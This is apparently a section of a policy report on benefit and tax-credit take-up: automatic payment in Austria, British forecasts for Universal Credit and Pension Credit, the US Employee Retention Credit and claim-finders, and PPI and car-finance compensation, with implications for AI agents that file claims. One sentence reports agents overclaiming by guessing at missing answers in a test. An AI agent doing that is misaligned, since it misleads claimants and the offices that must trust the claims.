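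An automatic payment can be cheap to administer. Austria's government budgeted €363,000 for software, plus €860,000 a year for printing and postage, which is less than €1 a year for each of the million people it expected to reach. Processing a food stamp application in Pennsylvania cost about $267, although a food stamp office has to check much more than a tax office does.

The government expected most of the savings to go to citizens. It calculated that claiming the outstanding refunds themselves would have taken people about 1.58 million hours, or roughly an hour and a half each. It expected people who already filed to save another 1.95 million hours, but only if they stopped filing and waited for the automatic refund. Its cost estimate includes no reduction in tax office staff.

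### The data and rules that automation needs

An office can automate a payment only if it has every fact that decides the claim. Austria could start with payslips because employers already sent them to the tax office. From 2017 it also required charities and churches to report donations and contributions, which cost them about €6 million a year. These reports replaced entries that taxpayers had made themselves, about 2.3 million of them on returns for 2012.

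Agencies also have to match records that belong to the same person. Frey notes that countries usually do this through a personal identifier that several agencies share, or through a social registry, a central list of people and their circumstances. Belgium, Chile, Estonia and France increasingly use linked records to identify who qualifies for a benefit, but only a handful of programmes, such as child benefits in a few countries, enrol people automatically.

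Simple rules make the matching easier. Osório de Barros and colleagues criticised Portugal for using different criteria for electricity and gas, and proposed a single test of household income adjusted for household size. The office also needs a way to deliver the money. Portugal could attach its discount to an electricity contract, but people buy bottled gas without a contract. The evaluators advised against extending the discount to bottled gas, partly because a recipient could pass the cylinder to another household.

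Governments could remove some obstacles to automatic payment by filling gaps in their data. For Pension Credit, British officials could collect the missing information on savings and housing costs, or simplify the rules so that they need less of it, though people would still have to claim if the rules were only simplified. Automatic payment of food stamps would need a register of who shares meals, which is harder to build. Linked records also miss many undocumented residents, informal workers and homeless people, whom Frey says governments reach better through outreach.

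Other entitlements depend on judgement. No database records how much help someone needs to wash or dress, so an official has to assess a claim for Personal Independence Payment or Attendance Allowance. Carer's Allowance depends partly on hours of care that usually only the family can count. Discretionary hardship grants have no fixed rule to automate.

Automatic payment is therefore a poor guide to what agents could do for these benefits. An agent can help a claimant describe a disability and gather medical letters, so it could increase the number of claims for a benefit that no government could pay automatically. The office would still have to judge each claim, so its workload would grow.

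Automatic payments still need checks, because a matching error can affect thousands of people at once, whereas a mistake on a form usually affects one. Brunner (2023), a later Austrian finance minister, told parliament that the tax office applies the same risk analysis to automatic assessments as to requested ones.

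## Universal Credit and Pension Credit: two British forecasts of take-up

People in Britain still have to claim most benefits, but the government has made some claims simpler. Universal Credit, the main benefit for people of working age, replaced six older benefits and tax credits with one online claim. Official forecasters expected this to raise take-up and estimated the cost. In 2024 they had to forecast the effect of a different kind of change, when the government gave pensioners a new reason to claim Pension Credit without changing the benefit's own rules.

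### How forecasters put a price on take-up

The *Welfare trends report* (2018) explains how the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), Britain's official independent budget forecaster, forecast spending on Universal Credit. The OBR normally starts from recent spending on a benefit, but Universal Credit had too short a history for this. The OBR therefore forecast what the old benefits would have cost, estimated how much more or less Universal Credit would cost if it already covered everyone, and phased in the difference as claimants moved across.

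A DWP model calculated what each family in the Family Resources Survey was due under both systems. Analysts scaled the old entitlements down, partly at random, to match past take-up rates, because the model would otherwise have assumed that everyone claimed. They then grouped families by what they had done under the old system and assumed a response for each group.

| Under the old system, the family | Assumed response to Universal Credit |
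|---|---|
| Claimed everything it was due | Keeps claiming, though some give up awards under £4,000 a year |
| Claimed some benefits but not others | Receives everything it is due, though some give up awards under £4,000 |
| Claimed nothing, and an employee would now gain | 20% claim |
| Claimed nothing, and a self-employed person would now gain | 10% claim |
| Claimed nothing and was out of work | No change |
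| Was not entitled to anything | Claims at rates similar to those for the old benefits |

Most of the expected cost came from families who had claimed some benefits but not others. A low-paid worker might have received tax credits from the tax authority but never applied to the council for Housing Benefit. Universal Credit covers both in one claim, so that worker would get the housing money too. The OBR put the cost at about £2.5 billion a year once the rollout was complete, and DWP's *Universal Credit Programme Full Business Case Summary* (2018) put it at £2.4 billion. Either figure is about 4 per cent of the £63.2 billion that the old benefits would have cost in 2022/23.

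The OBR expected Universal Credit to save £1.0 billion in 2022/23, the difference between £10.7 billion of savings and £9.6 billion of costs. With no rise in take-up, the saving would have been about £3.5 billion, so the published figure largely obscured the cost of higher take-up. The OBR's first estimates had shown a net cost, and cuts to the amount people could earn before losing benefit did much to turn it into a saving, according to the OBR's *Work allowances and UC forecast revisions* (2018).

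Higher take-up was a cost in the budget forecast, but DWP's business case counted it as a gain to society because an extra pound is worth more to someone on a low income. DWP valued the extra take-up at around £15 billion over ten years.

The OBR also expected Universal Credit to put some people off claiming. Many people in work would have to meet conditions such as looking for more hours, and could lose money if they did not. New claimants had to wait at least five weeks for their first payment, and press coverage was negative. The OBR assumed that these deterrents would reduce take-up by about 3 percentage points among people who already claimed at least one benefit. It warned that nobody would be able to check the forecast properly, because DWP could not say what Universal Credit claimants would have received under the old system.

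### What happened to working-age take-up

DWP still has no official take-up rate for Universal Credit. *Unclaimed Support* (Popova, Vella and colleagues, 2026), a University of Essex paper, estimates one for 2008 to 2023 with a method close to the one DWP uses for pensioners. It differs mainly in using public data and UKMOD, a tax-benefit model that anyone can use. The Family Resources Survey could not show which eligible people would have been on the old benefits and which on Universal Credit, so the paper treats them as one group.

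Take-up of these benefits was about 65 to 70 per cent until 2015. It then fell gradually to around 60 per cent by 2023, apart from a brief rise in 2021.

To look for reasons, Popova and colleagues split the change since 2008 into parts. In simplified form,

change in take-up = (X₁ − X₀)B₀ + X₀(B₁ − B₀) + (X₁ − X₀)(B₁ − B₀).

Here *X* stands for the characteristics of eligible people, such as age, disability and income, and *B* for how strongly each characteristic affects the chance of claiming. The subscript 0 means 2008 and 1 means a later year. The first term is the change that would have happened if only *X* had changed, and the second is the change if only *B* had changed. The last term is the interaction between the two.

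By 2023, take-up was about 5 percentage points lower than in 2008. Changes in the characteristics of eligible people, such as being older and more often disabled, should have raised it by 3 to 7 points. But people with the same characteristics had become less likely to claim, which alone would have lowered take-up by about 15 points. Popova and colleagues suggest that the rollout of Universal Credit and its stricter conditions could be responsible, though their method cannot separate these from changes in awareness or attitudes.

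The timing only partly supports that explanation. The negative effect was largest around 2018, at about 20 points, when fewer than a fifth of claimants had moved to Universal Credit, and smaller in later years, when most had. Universal Credit reached new claimants before existing ones, and nobody could make a new claim for the old benefits after December 2018, so its effect may have been larger than the share of people on it implies. Even so, something else was probably reducing claims before most people had any contact with Universal Credit.

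During the pandemic, the government added £20 a week to Universal Credit, relaxed the requirement to look for work and suspended a rule that reduced awards for many self-employed people. Take-up rose in 2021, mainly among people without a disability, and then fell back. Because the form was already online, this fits the idea that the size of the award and the conditions attached to it matter more than the form. The evidence is weak, though, because the pandemic changed so much else.

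Errors in the survey could distort the trend. Its count of Universal Credit recipients is about 30 per cent below the number in official records. If that gap has widened, part of the measured fall is not real. But before 2019 the public data did not use official records to correct people's answers, so the early estimates are probably too low and the true fall could be larger.

These results do not prove the £2.4 billion forecast wrong, because the two measure different things. Suppose a family was due £5,000 a year in tax credits and £3,000 in help with rent, but claimed only the tax credits. If Universal Credit then paid it the full £8,000, spending on the family would rise by 60 per cent, but it would count as one claimant before and after. Popova and colleagues counted claimants, so their figures would hardly show the gain that the forecasters expected. Their figures do cast doubt on the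 idea that a simpler system brings in people who claimed nothing before. DWP has told Parliament, in an answer reproduced by Parallel Parliament, that it cannot fully assess the business case until the move to Universal Credit is complete.

Eligible people who do not claim tend to be better off than those who do. In 2023, take-up was 24 percentage points lower in the highest-earning quarter of eligible people than in the lowest. The averages in the paper imply that a typical non-claimant was due about 43 per cent as much as a typical claimant, which suggests that the £11.1 billion estimate of unclaimed Universal Credit is much too high.

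### The rush for Pension Credit

On 29 July 2024 the government announced that it would restrict the Winter Fuel Payment in England and Wales to pensioner households on Pension Credit or certain other benefits. Until then, nearly all pensioners had received it. In previous years it had been worth £250 to £600 to most of them, according to GB News' *Winter Fuel Payment cuts to hit an extra 150,000 pensioners under Labour*.

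The government expected some people who lost the payment to get it back by claiming Pension Credit. The Resolution Foundation's *Cold comfort* reports that the government assumed take-up would rise by 5 percentage points, or about 100,000 families, close to the 95,000 extra claims DWP budgeted for. Ministers ran a publicity campaign, and DWP wrote to 120,000 pensioners who might be entitled, as the BBC reported.

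Pensioners made 150,000 claims in the 16 weeks after the announcement, an increase of 145 per cent, according to Which?'s *5 other ways to get support*. The surge then faded. The table compares the year before the announcement, the year after it, and the most recent financial year, which overlaps with the end of the surge.

| | Year to July 2024 | Year to July 2025 | April 2025 to March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
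| Applications | 222,100 | 320,300 | 211,125 |
| Awards | 123,900 | 181,100 | 138,165 |
| Decisions without an award | about 87,000 | 163,500 | 86,520 |
| Share of decisions without an award | 41% | 47% | 39% |

The figures for the surge year come from *Pension Credit claims up 46% after winter fuel payment rule change* (Workplace Journal, 2025) and *Pension credit claims stabilise after government U-turn on winter fuel payments* (Vahey, 2025). The figures in the column before are calculated from the year-on-year changes in those articles. For the latest year, applications and awards come from *Pension Credit applications see sharp annual decline* (Workplace Journal, 2026), and refusals come from *Pension Credit applications plummet after Winter Fuel Payment U-turns, DWP confirms* (O'Donnell, 2026).

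DWP made 57,200 more awards in the year after the announcement than in the year before. That is about three-fifths of what the costing assumed, although other changes between the two years may also have affected the number. Awards in 2025/26 were still above their earlier level, even allowing for some from the backlog, so the surge does not seem to have consisted only of claims that people would soon have made anyway.

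Decisions without an award rose by about 76,500, which was 57 per cent of the additional decisions. There were 1.7 extra applications for each extra award, or 2.3 extra decisions if the count includes older claims that DWP cleared during the year. In Pennsylvania, where the letters went only to people who probably qualified, there were about 1.4 extra applications for each extra award. The British announcement reached every pensioner, including many just above the income limit.

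The queue of claims grew quickly, peaking at about 85,600 in the week of 16 December 2024, or 21 weeks' work at the pace of the year before the announcement. The peak is calculated from DWP's August 2025 figures, when 12,100 claims were waiting, 73,500 fewer than at the peak. People in the queue at its peak were still waiting in midwinter to learn whether they would get Pension Credit and the heating payment that came with it.

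DWP then cleared most of the queue within eight months. Between the announcement and late May 2025, it decided 308,800 claims, 74 per cent more than in the same period a year earlier. German social courts, by contrast, completed fewer suits as their caseload grew. A Pension Credit decision depends mainly on income and savings, which trained staff can check fairly quickly, so a benefit office can probably recover from a surge much faster than a court. The demand also came in a single wave, whereas a permanent rise of the same size would have required DWP to keep the extra capacity.

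### The effect on the planned saving

The restriction was supposed to save £1.5 billion a year. How much the extra Pension Credit claims reduced that saving depends on what each claim cost.

| Basis of the estimate | Cost of each extra claim | Extra claims | Total a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average due to families missing out in 2023/24 | £2,600 | 57,200 | £149 million |
| Average existing claim (Steve Webb, a former pensions minister) | £3,900 | about 60,000 | £234 million |
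| Award plus the further help it opens up (Policy in Practice) | £6,800 | 58,600 | £398 million |

Webb's figures come from the BBC's *The winter fuel payment U-turn in numbers*. The £2,600 figure may be the best guide to the award itself, since in other cases people who needed a prompt to claim were due less than existing claimants. But that figure leaves out help such as council tax support, which Policy in Practice includes.

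Policy in Practice says that the Treasury had budgeted around £400 million for extra claims, which is about £4,200 each for 95,000 claims. If Policy in Practice's figure of £6,800 per claim is right, the government expected far too many new claimants and allowed far too little for each, and the two errors almost exactly cancelled out. A later forecast would get the total wrong if it repeated only one of them.

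Policy in Practice concludes that the scheme probably saved the Treasury almost nothing, and welcomes this because more pensioners got money they were due. The extra claims cost £398 million, only about a quarter of the £1.5 billion saving, so their cost alone cannot support the conclusion that almost nothing was saved. It could have cancelled most of the saving only after ministers changed the policy.

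They did so in June 2025. According to the UK government's *Means testing Winter Fuel Payment at over £35,000 taxable income per annum* (2025), all pensioners in England and Wales would get the payment again from the following winter. The government would recover it through the tax system from those with taxable income above £35,000, unless they received Pension Credit or a similar benefit. The expected saving fell to £450 million a year, and the BBC reported that Webb's £234 million would offset about half of that. The cost of running the new income test would reduce the saving further.

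So the reversal cost the Treasury at least £1 billion a year, several times the cost of the extra claims. Neither the original costing nor a better estimate of take-up would have predicted that. Pensioners who had successfully claimed because of the original policy could also keep their awards for as long as they qualified, even though most no longer needed them to get the heating payment.

### Publicity, money and an easier form

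Pension Credit is a better test of these causes than a comparison with Universal Credit, because the benefit changed little while the government tried different ways of getting people to claim. DWP added an online form in May 2020. Its notes on the take-up statistics describe a continuing campaign on television, on radio and in doctors' surgeries that began in April 2022. During 2023/24, the government also paid Pension Credit claimants three Cost of Living Payments worth £900 in total.

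None of this visibly raised take-up. The official estimate was 65 per cent in 2022/23 and 62 per cent in 2023/24. Popova and colleagues also found take-up in 2023 about 7 to 8 percentage points below its 2008 level, although their estimates for Pension Credit are much lower than the official ones and very uncertain. The online form and the payments may have stopped take-up from falling further.

The 2024 announcement differed in that it threatened to take away a payment people were used to getting without asking, and it led the news for months. Age UK's *1.1 million women pensioners live in poverty* says that families missing out on Pension Credit were already due £50 a week on average, far more than the heating payment. If the amount at stake had been the main obstacle, many of them would already have claimed. Publicity about losing the heating payment seems to have prompted more claims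 than the larger gain from Pension Credit, which few people had noticed.

Alternatively, a pensioner due only £3 a week might have thought Pension Credit not worth claiming until it also protected a heating payment. If many of the extra claimants were like this, their awards should be small, and the value of the heating payment would explain much of the rise in claims. Data on the size of awards made between August 2024 and July 2025 could settle this.

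About 2.4 million families were entitled to Pension Credit in 2023/24, so even this rush, with 57,200 extra awards, would raise take-up by only about 2.4 percentage points, half of what the government assumed. DWP's estimates for 2024/25, the newest official statistics, can capture only part of that rise, because they average the number of recipients over the year and many awards started late in it. A rise of one or two points is also hard to distinguish from the usual movement in the survey-based take-up estimate, which fell by three points the year before.

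### What the two cases imply for AI agents

In its 2018 report, the OBR said that websites teaching people to get the most out of a new benefit were a risk to its forecast, but it did not estimate the size of that risk. AI agents pose a similar risk, and the two British cases help to estimate it.

The Pension Credit rush brought in between 6 and 8 of every 100 families who had been missing out, depending on the estimate of how many there were. This is slightly above the central figure of 5 per cent suggested by the trials of letters and prompts, and well below the high figure of 12 per cent. To reach 12 per cent, agents would have to do more than months of national news coverage, a government campaign and a heating payment did together. This is possible because an agent can also fill in the form, but 12 per cent is still an ambitious assumption for people who currently claim nothing.

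Forecasts should assume a separate, higher take-up rate for people who already claim one benefit. The OBR assumed that nearly all of them would receive the rest of what they were due under Universal Credit, but at most a fifth of those who claimed nothing would. An agent that had helped someone claim Pension Credit would already hold most of the details needed for council tax support or a water discount. Popova and colleagues cite British and German research showing that people who have claimed before are much more likely to claim again. Take-up among existing claimants would still be lower than the OBR assumed, because the agent would have to make each claim separately and a different office might have to approve it.

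Universal Credit claimants also have to meet a work coach, which an AI agent cannot do for them, while Pension Credit has no such condition. A forecast that applied one rate to every benefit would therefore probably attribute too much of the extra spending to Universal Credit.

Although the government overestimated the number of new Pension Credit awards, DWP still had to decide far more claims than usual. AI agents could make claims arrive faster in the next rush, because a pensioner who asked an agent about a cut reported in the news might have an application ready the same day. Whether more of those applications failed would depend on how carefully the agent checked income and savings first.

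More evidence on non-AI prompts to claim may come soon. DWP's *Pension Credit journeys* (2026) describes a trial it has run of targeted messages to eligible pensioners, and EconoTimes' *UK Plans to Mail 660,000 Pension Credit Leaflets in Seven Areas* (2026) reports a mailing that DWP announced in October 2026. Comparing claims in those areas with claims elsewhere would show the effect of a plain leaflet. But an AI-driven surge in claims has become harder to detect early, because in May 2026 DWP cut its statistics on Pension Credit claims from four releases a year to one, covering only complete financial years. A surge that began in April 2027 might not appear in them until May 2028.

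## The US Employee Retention Credit: a tax relief that cost far more than forecast

In 2024, British officials overestimated the number of new Pension Credit awards. American officials made the opposite mistake, on a far larger scale, with the Employee Retention Credit, a pandemic tax credit for employers that kept paying their staff. They estimated that it would cost $78 billion, but by June 2025 the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) had paid $283 billion. Employers could claim years after paying the wages, and many did so at the urging of claim-finders, firms that find and file claims for a fee or a share of the award.

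### Who qualified, and for how much

Congress created the credit in March 2020. *COVID-19 Relief* (2026), a review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, describes the original rules. An employer qualified if a government order had fully or partly suspended its business, or if its gross receipts had fallen by more than half from the same quarter of 2019. The credit was worth half of the wages it covered, up to $5,000 per employee for 2020. If the credit exceeded the employer's payroll tax, the IRS paid the employer the difference. Employers that had borrowed from the Paycheck Protection Program, a larger scheme of forgivable loans, could not claim the credit.

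Three later laws changed this:

- **December 2020.** Congress let employers with these loans claim, even for 2020, if they did not count the same wages twice. For 2021, receipts only had to be more than 20 per cent below their 2019 level, and the maximum became $7,000 per employee per quarter.
- **March 2021.** Congress extended the credit to the end of 2021 and opened it to some new businesses.
- **November 2021.** Congress ended it for wages paid after 30 September 2021, except at those new businesses.

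An employer could therefore get up to $5,000 per employee for 2020 and $7,000 for each of three quarters of 2021, a total of $26,000. That is more than five times the original maximum. A restaurant with 20 staff could receive up to $520,000.

Employers could claim the credit on their regular payroll tax return or by amending an old one. The deadline for amendments was April 2024 for 2020 wages and April 2025 for 2021 wages. About 86 per cent of the claims the IRS processed by mid-2025 came on amended returns, which employers could file only on paper until 2024.

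### The costings and the payments

The Joint Committee on Taxation, which estimates the cost of tax laws for Congress, estimated that the first version of the credit would cost $55 billion. *The Cost of the Employee Retention Tax Credit* (Murphy, 2025) adds up the committee's later estimates: $21 billion and $10 billion more for the two laws that widened the credit, and $8 billion less for the November 2021 law. Some accounts, such as the Peter G. Peterson Foundation's *These Tax Expenditures Cost Billions More Than Anticipated*, give about $85 billion, which is roughly the total before the November 2021 law.

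| | Official costing, $ billion | Paid, $ billion |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 and 2021 | 76 | 48 |
| 2022 | 1 | 94 |
| 2023 | under 1 | 89 |
| 2024 to June 2025 | under 1 a year | 52 |
| Total | 78 | 283 |

The costings use fiscal years, which start in October, while the payments use calendar years and exclude some money that the IRS later recovered. Murphy, writing for the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, expected a final cost of $302 billion.

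The credit at first cost much less than forecast. The Tax Foundation, an American research group, reported early figures of about 26,600 employers and $4.5 billion. According to the Committee for Responsible Federal Budget's *Employee Retention Credit Faces 7X Cost Overrun*, this low uptake led official forecasters to estimate a much lower cost for the extensions. They assumed, as benefit forecasts usually do, that those who had not claimed would still not claim. But uptake was low partly because employers with forgivable loans could not claim, and Congress lifted that ban in the same law that first extended the credit.

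Claims then arrived late. The IRS processed fewer than 80,000 in 2020 and more than 1.6 million in 2022, when unemployment was back at its pre-pandemic level. It paid about 83 per cent of the money from 2022 onwards. A payment in 2023 could not affect whether an employer kept someone on in 2020, so most of the spending did little for the credit's stated purpose, even when the employer was entitled to it. Higher take-up is therefore harder to defend as the law working as intended than it is for a benefit like Pension Credit.

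### Wider rules, higher take-up and improper claims

Payments under the credit were $228 billion above the original estimate of $55 billion. In the official estimates, rule changes account for only $23 billion of the excess, about a tenth. The rest would then come from higher take-up and improper claims.

The rule changes probably explain much more. If the original cost had simply grown in line with the maximum per employee, it would have reached

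$55 billion × (26,000 ÷ 5,000) = $286 billion,

almost exactly what the IRS paid. This is a crude calculation. It assumes that the same employers qualified throughout, although most shutdown orders had ended by the third quarter of 2021. It also leaves out newly eligible employers, and the IRS counts about 1 million that used both the credit and the forgivable loans. Still, it shows that valid claims alone could have cost far more than $78 billion, so the overrun is a poor measure of fraud or error.

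There is no official estimate of the proportion of claims that were improper. In February 2022 the IRS concluded that the credit was at significant risk of improper payments, which legally required it to estimate how many there were. In August the Treasury argued that an estimate would be of little value because most pandemic payments would be over before it was due. The IRS paid about $183 billion in claims after that fiscal year ended. GAO still wants an estimate, but the IRS says the cost would outweigh the benefit.

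The partial figures on the share of claims that were ineligible differ widely. When the IRS stopped processing new claims in 2023, it cited anecdotal reports from tax professionals that 95 per cent or more of recent claims were ineligible. One IRS division examined claims before payment and found a change in the tax owed in 99 per cent of cases in fiscal 2023 and 94 per cent in 2024, but staff had selected these claims for review, so the rates cannot be applied to all claims. By April 2025 the IRS had refused, reversed or recovered about 214,000 claims, or some 4 per cent of the nearly 5 million it had processed by June. This probably understates the ineligible share, because the IRS had paid most of the money before it tightened its checks. The share was probably highest among late claims, which claim-finders did most to encourage.

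### How claim-finders won business

In November 2022, *As Pandemic Aid Dries Up, Businesses Chase Covid Tax Credit* (Simon and Rubin, 2022) described a "cottage industry" of firms that helped employers claim the credit. They advertised on radio, online and on social media. Some charged a large fee in advance, and others took a share of the refund. The average claim that the IRS processed was worth about $57,000, and an employer could file one for each quarter. If a firm took 15 per cent, for illustration, it would earn about $8,500 per claim, which could cover substantial advertising.

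Vague rules made their work easier. The law did not define a partial suspension, and there was no central list of state and local shutdown orders. Employers did not have to state on the tax return which of the two tests they met, so wrong claims were hard to tell from valid ones. The IRS's lawyers said the vagueness also deterred cautious employers who might have qualified.

A wrong claim also carried little risk. Since 2007, people who claim too large an income tax refund have faced a penalty of 20 per cent of the excess, but until July 2025 the penalty did not cover payroll taxes. If the IRS spotted a wrong claim before paying it, the employer would probably just be refused. IRS officials think promoters used this to convince employers that they had nothing to lose.

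The effect of the missing penalty is easy to calculate. Ignoring the employer's time,

expected gain = p(1 − f)A − (1 − p)sA.

Here *A* is the amount claimed, *p* is the chance that the IRS pays and never recovers the money, *f* is the claim-finder's share and *s* is the penalty rate. If *s* is zero, any claim with some chance of success is worth filing for the employer. If *f* and *s* are both 20 per cent, a claim is worth filing only if *p* is above 20 per cent. The claim-finder expects to earn *pfA* whatever the penalty on the employer, so it gains from very weak claims if filing them costs little.

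Murphy cites research by the economist Lucas Goodman, who found that using one of the most aggressive tax preparers raised an employer's likelihood of claiming from 27 to 95 per cent. This means that about 93 of every 100 employers who would not otherwise have claimed did so, compared with 12 of every 100 non-claimants in the Pennsylvania trial of phone help. The comparison overstates how well claim-finders raise take-up, because some of their clients did not qualify. Some may also have chosen an aggressive preparer because they already wanted to claim.

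Tax preparers can also help firms claim money they are plainly due. Zwick (2021), in *The Costs of Corporate Tax Complexity*, found that only 37 per cent of eligible firms claimed refunds for tax losses, and that sophisticated preparers raised the rate among small firms. Similar businesses operate outside American tax. Claims companies in Britain handle consumer compensation cases for a share of the award, and the Netherlands has limited the fees paid to claim-finders in property tax cases.

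### The halt to processing

The IRS reacted slowly. The number of claims it flagged for possible examination had risen by more than 10,000 per cent by March 2022, but it did not warn employers about the schemes until that October. On 14 September 2023 it stopped processing new claims. By then it had paid $230 billion, about three-quarters of the expected final cost. It had 600,000 claims waiting and was receiving 50,000 more a week.

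Murphy estimates that the credit would have cost $567 billion without the halt. That projection extends the rapid growth of 2023, so the $265 billion difference from his final figure is uncertain. Some of that money would probably have gone to eligible employers, so the difference also does not measure improper claims.

During the halt, the IRS digitised its paper claims and built a model to sort more than a million of them by risk. It refused the riskiest, paid the safest and ran further tests on the rest. It also let employers withdraw unpaid claims, and by January 2025 they had asked to withdraw $829 million worth. Employers who had been paid in error could disclose the mistake and keep 20 per cent of the money, or 15 per cent in a second round. These disclosures led to nearly $1 billion in assessments.

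Together the two schemes dealt with less than 1 per cent of what the IRS paid. Ignoring interest and penalties, an employer that could keep 20 per cent of its credit by disclosing an invalid claim was better off staying silent if it thought the chance of having to repay was below 80 per cent. Criminal investigators opened 545 cases, covering over $5.6 billion, but these had produced only 38 convictions by February 2025.

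The halt also hurt employers with valid claims. The IRS intended it to last until December 2023, but didn't resume processing until August 2024. It had promised to keep working through older claims, but their number stayed at 792,000 from October 2023 to April 2024 because staff were handling only hardship cases. Employers kept filing, and by October 2024 the backlog had reached 1.2 million. The average processing time rose from 71 days in 2022 to 546 days in early 2025.

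The IRS has to pay interest on late refunds, so the delay that protected public money from bad claims also increased the cost of valid ones. California Insider's *IRS's Top Problem Is Unpaid COVID Relief for 1 Million Businesses* reports an official estimate of $8.1 billion in interest.

### The 2025 law and the claims still in dispute

In July 2025 Congress barred some claims that employers had already filed. The ban covers claims filed after 31 January 2024 for the third quarter of 2021 and, at new businesses, for the fourth quarter, according to a note by the law firm Covington, *Reconciliation Bill Affects Pending ERC Claims, Cracks Down on ERC Promoters* (2025). The House of Representatives had wanted to bar every pending claim filed after that date.

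The ban applies only to claims the IRS had not yet paid. If two employers had filed identical, valid claims on the same day in March 2024, and the IRS had paid only one by the end of June 2025, that employer would have kept its refund and the other would have received nothing. The law's provisions on the credit were officially estimated to save only $1.6 billion over four years, so closing the relief retrospectively did little to reverse the overrun.

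The same law extended the 20 per cent penalty to payroll tax claims and gave the IRS six years to pursue some incorrect claims. It also introduced penalties for promoters who fail to check that their clients qualify.

The IRS told GAO that by 31 December 2025 it had closed all claims except about 41,000 under examination or appeal, but it gave no evidence and did not define "closed". Employers have two years from a refusal letter to appeal, so those refused in late 2025 can appeal until late 2027. The number of staff handling appeals fell by 29 per cent in 2025, according to the *Annual Report to Congress* (2025) of the Taxpayer Advocate Service, an independent body within the IRS.

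In April 2025 a federal court in Arizona refused to stop the IRS from using its risk model. The plaintiffs, including ERC Today, wanted IRS employees to review each claim individually, and their appeal was still pending that December. Lundstedt (2026), in *Tri-State, First Source and the ERC refund clock*, reported in June that recent cases and IRS actions were changing how employers contest refusals. The credit's final cost will depend partly on those cases.

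### Claim-finders and AI agents compared

An AI agent could do much of a claim-finder's work, but on different terms.

| | Claim-finder | AI agent on a subscription |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of a claim | Advertising and staff, often recovered through a share of the refund | Probably a few dollars of computing at most |
| Gain to the provider from a doubtful claim | A share of the refund if the office pays | None directly |
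| Who answers for a mistake | Mainly the employer who signs | The claimant who signs |

A firm that finds claims for clients needs refunds large enough to cover its costs. An AI agent can pursue a £150 discount as easily as a $57,000 credit, so agents would probably add more claims than the American firms did, with much less money at stake in each. Compared with the US credit, this would put more strain on the offices that process claims and less on budgets.

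A company that sells an agent by subscription has less reason to overclaim, but agents can overclaim even without a motive, for example by guessing at missing answers as they did in Propel's test. A claim-finder that used agents would prepare claims at very low cost and earn a commission on each success, and this arrangement is the most likely to repeat the American experience. The 2025 penalties would be a weak safeguard against ordinary agents, because the law defines a promoter partly by how much of its income comes from fees for this credit, and a general AI company would fall outside such a definition.

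The comparison with the Employee Retention Credit is weakest for means-tested benefits, where offices usually check income and savings before they pay. Wrong claims for these benefits mostly take up staff time, as in the rush for Pension Credit, whereas the IRS paid many Employee Retention Credit claims before looking for errors.

The credit also let employers claim for 18 months of past wages at once, so potential claims had already built up when the advertising began. Pension Credit mainly pays from the date of the claim, so a surge in claims would cost less at first, but the cost would continue for as long as the new claimants qualified.

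Governments would also find it harder to respond in the same way to a surge in benefit claims. The IRS could stop processing claims for almost a year because employers had paid the wages long before, although the halt caused some of them cash-flow problems. An office that stopped deciding Pension Credit claims would leave poor pensioners without money for food and heating. A long halt or a retrospective ban is a more plausible response to a surge in claims for tax reliefs and refunds, especially those that people can claim years later.

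## Compensation for mis-sold loans in Britain

The US credit came out of public money, but claims companies in Britain have mostly pursued money that banks and other lenders owe their customers. Their largest business was claims over payment protection insurance (PPI), which covered the repayments on a loan or credit card if the borrower fell ill or lost their job. Banks sold it to many people who could not have claimed on it, and to others who did not know they had bought it. Customers whose complaints succeeded got their premiums back with interest.

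### How the PPI bill grew

The banks at first set aside far too little to cover the costs. Lloyds Banking Group, the largest seller, set aside £3.2 billion in 2011, and by the end of 2019 the total had reached almost £22 billion. Although the banks knew how many policies they had sold, they had to guess how many customers would complain.

In 2014 the Supreme Court also widened the grounds for complaint by ruling, in a case known as Plevin, that hiding a very high commission on PPI could itself be unfair to the customer.

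To end complaints about payment protection insurance, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms, set a deadline of 29 August 2019 and publicised it for two years (FCA, *Payment protection insurance complaints deadline Final Report*, 2020). According to the FCA, customers made 3.7 million complaints in the first ten months of the campaign and 8.9 million in the last 14, so the monthly rate rose from 370,000 to about 636,000. By April 2020 customers had made 32.4 million complaints, nearly two-fifths of them during the campaign, and firms had paid over £38 billion.

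The FCA's *Motor Finance Consumer Redress Scheme*, a technical annex to its later rules on car loans, estimates that about 69 per cent of eligible customers claimed compensation for PPI. The estimate is based on 2015 surveys in which 47 per cent of eligible people had already complained, 12 per cent intended to and 16 per cent were unsure. The FCA attributes about 4 percentage points of PPI take-up to letters from firms and 7.5 points to its publicity campaign. The rush for Pension Credit raised take-up by only about 2.4 points, but PPI compensation was a lump sum and had a claims deadline.

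Claims companies handled 47 per cent of payment protection insurance cases by 2014. Consumer websites offered free template letters, and claims companies could send similar letters in bulk, so complaints cost almost nothing to write years before chatbots. Customers did not need to remember buying a policy, and during the campaign people sent firms 46.7 million enquiries to check whether they had one.

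The work then moved to the firms and the Financial Ombudsman Service, a free service that settles disputes between customers and financial firms. Customers can normally go to the ombudsman if a firm has not answered within eight weeks. The ombudsman received over 388,000 complaints of all kinds in 2018/19, according to Money Age's *305,000 complaints sent to Financial Ombudsman Service last year*. After the deadline, banks told the FCA that some customers might wait until the following summer for an answer, according to Mason's *Banks may take until next summer to respond to last-minute PPI claims* (2019). Firms took more than eight weeks to resolve 93 per cent of the PPI complaints they closed in the second half of 2020, according to the FCA's *Aggregate complaints data*.

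Late complaints may also have been weaker. The ombudsman upheld only 16.5 per cent of PPI complaints in the last quarter of 2019, according to the National Law Review (2020). But in most of these cases the firm had already refused to pay, whereas firms themselves paid in over 80 per cent of cases where the customer had held a policy.

### The rules for car loans

Many British drivers borrow through the car dealer, who earns a commission from the lender. The FCA published a compensation scheme for these loans in March 2026, covering agreements made between 6 April 2007 and 1 November 2024. According to the FCA's *Millions of car finance customers to get payouts this year* (2026), a loan qualifies if nobody clearly told the customer about at least one of the following:

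- **Discretionary commission.** The dealer could set a higher interest rate to earn more.
- **High commission.** It came to at least 39 per cent of the cost of credit and 10 per cent of the loan.
- **A tie.** The dealer used only one lender, or gave one lender the right of first refusal.

Interest-free loans do not qualify, nor do loans with a commission of £120 or less (£150 from April 2014). The scheme also excludes the largest 0.5 per cent of loans each year and some cases where the lender can prove the customer lost nothing.

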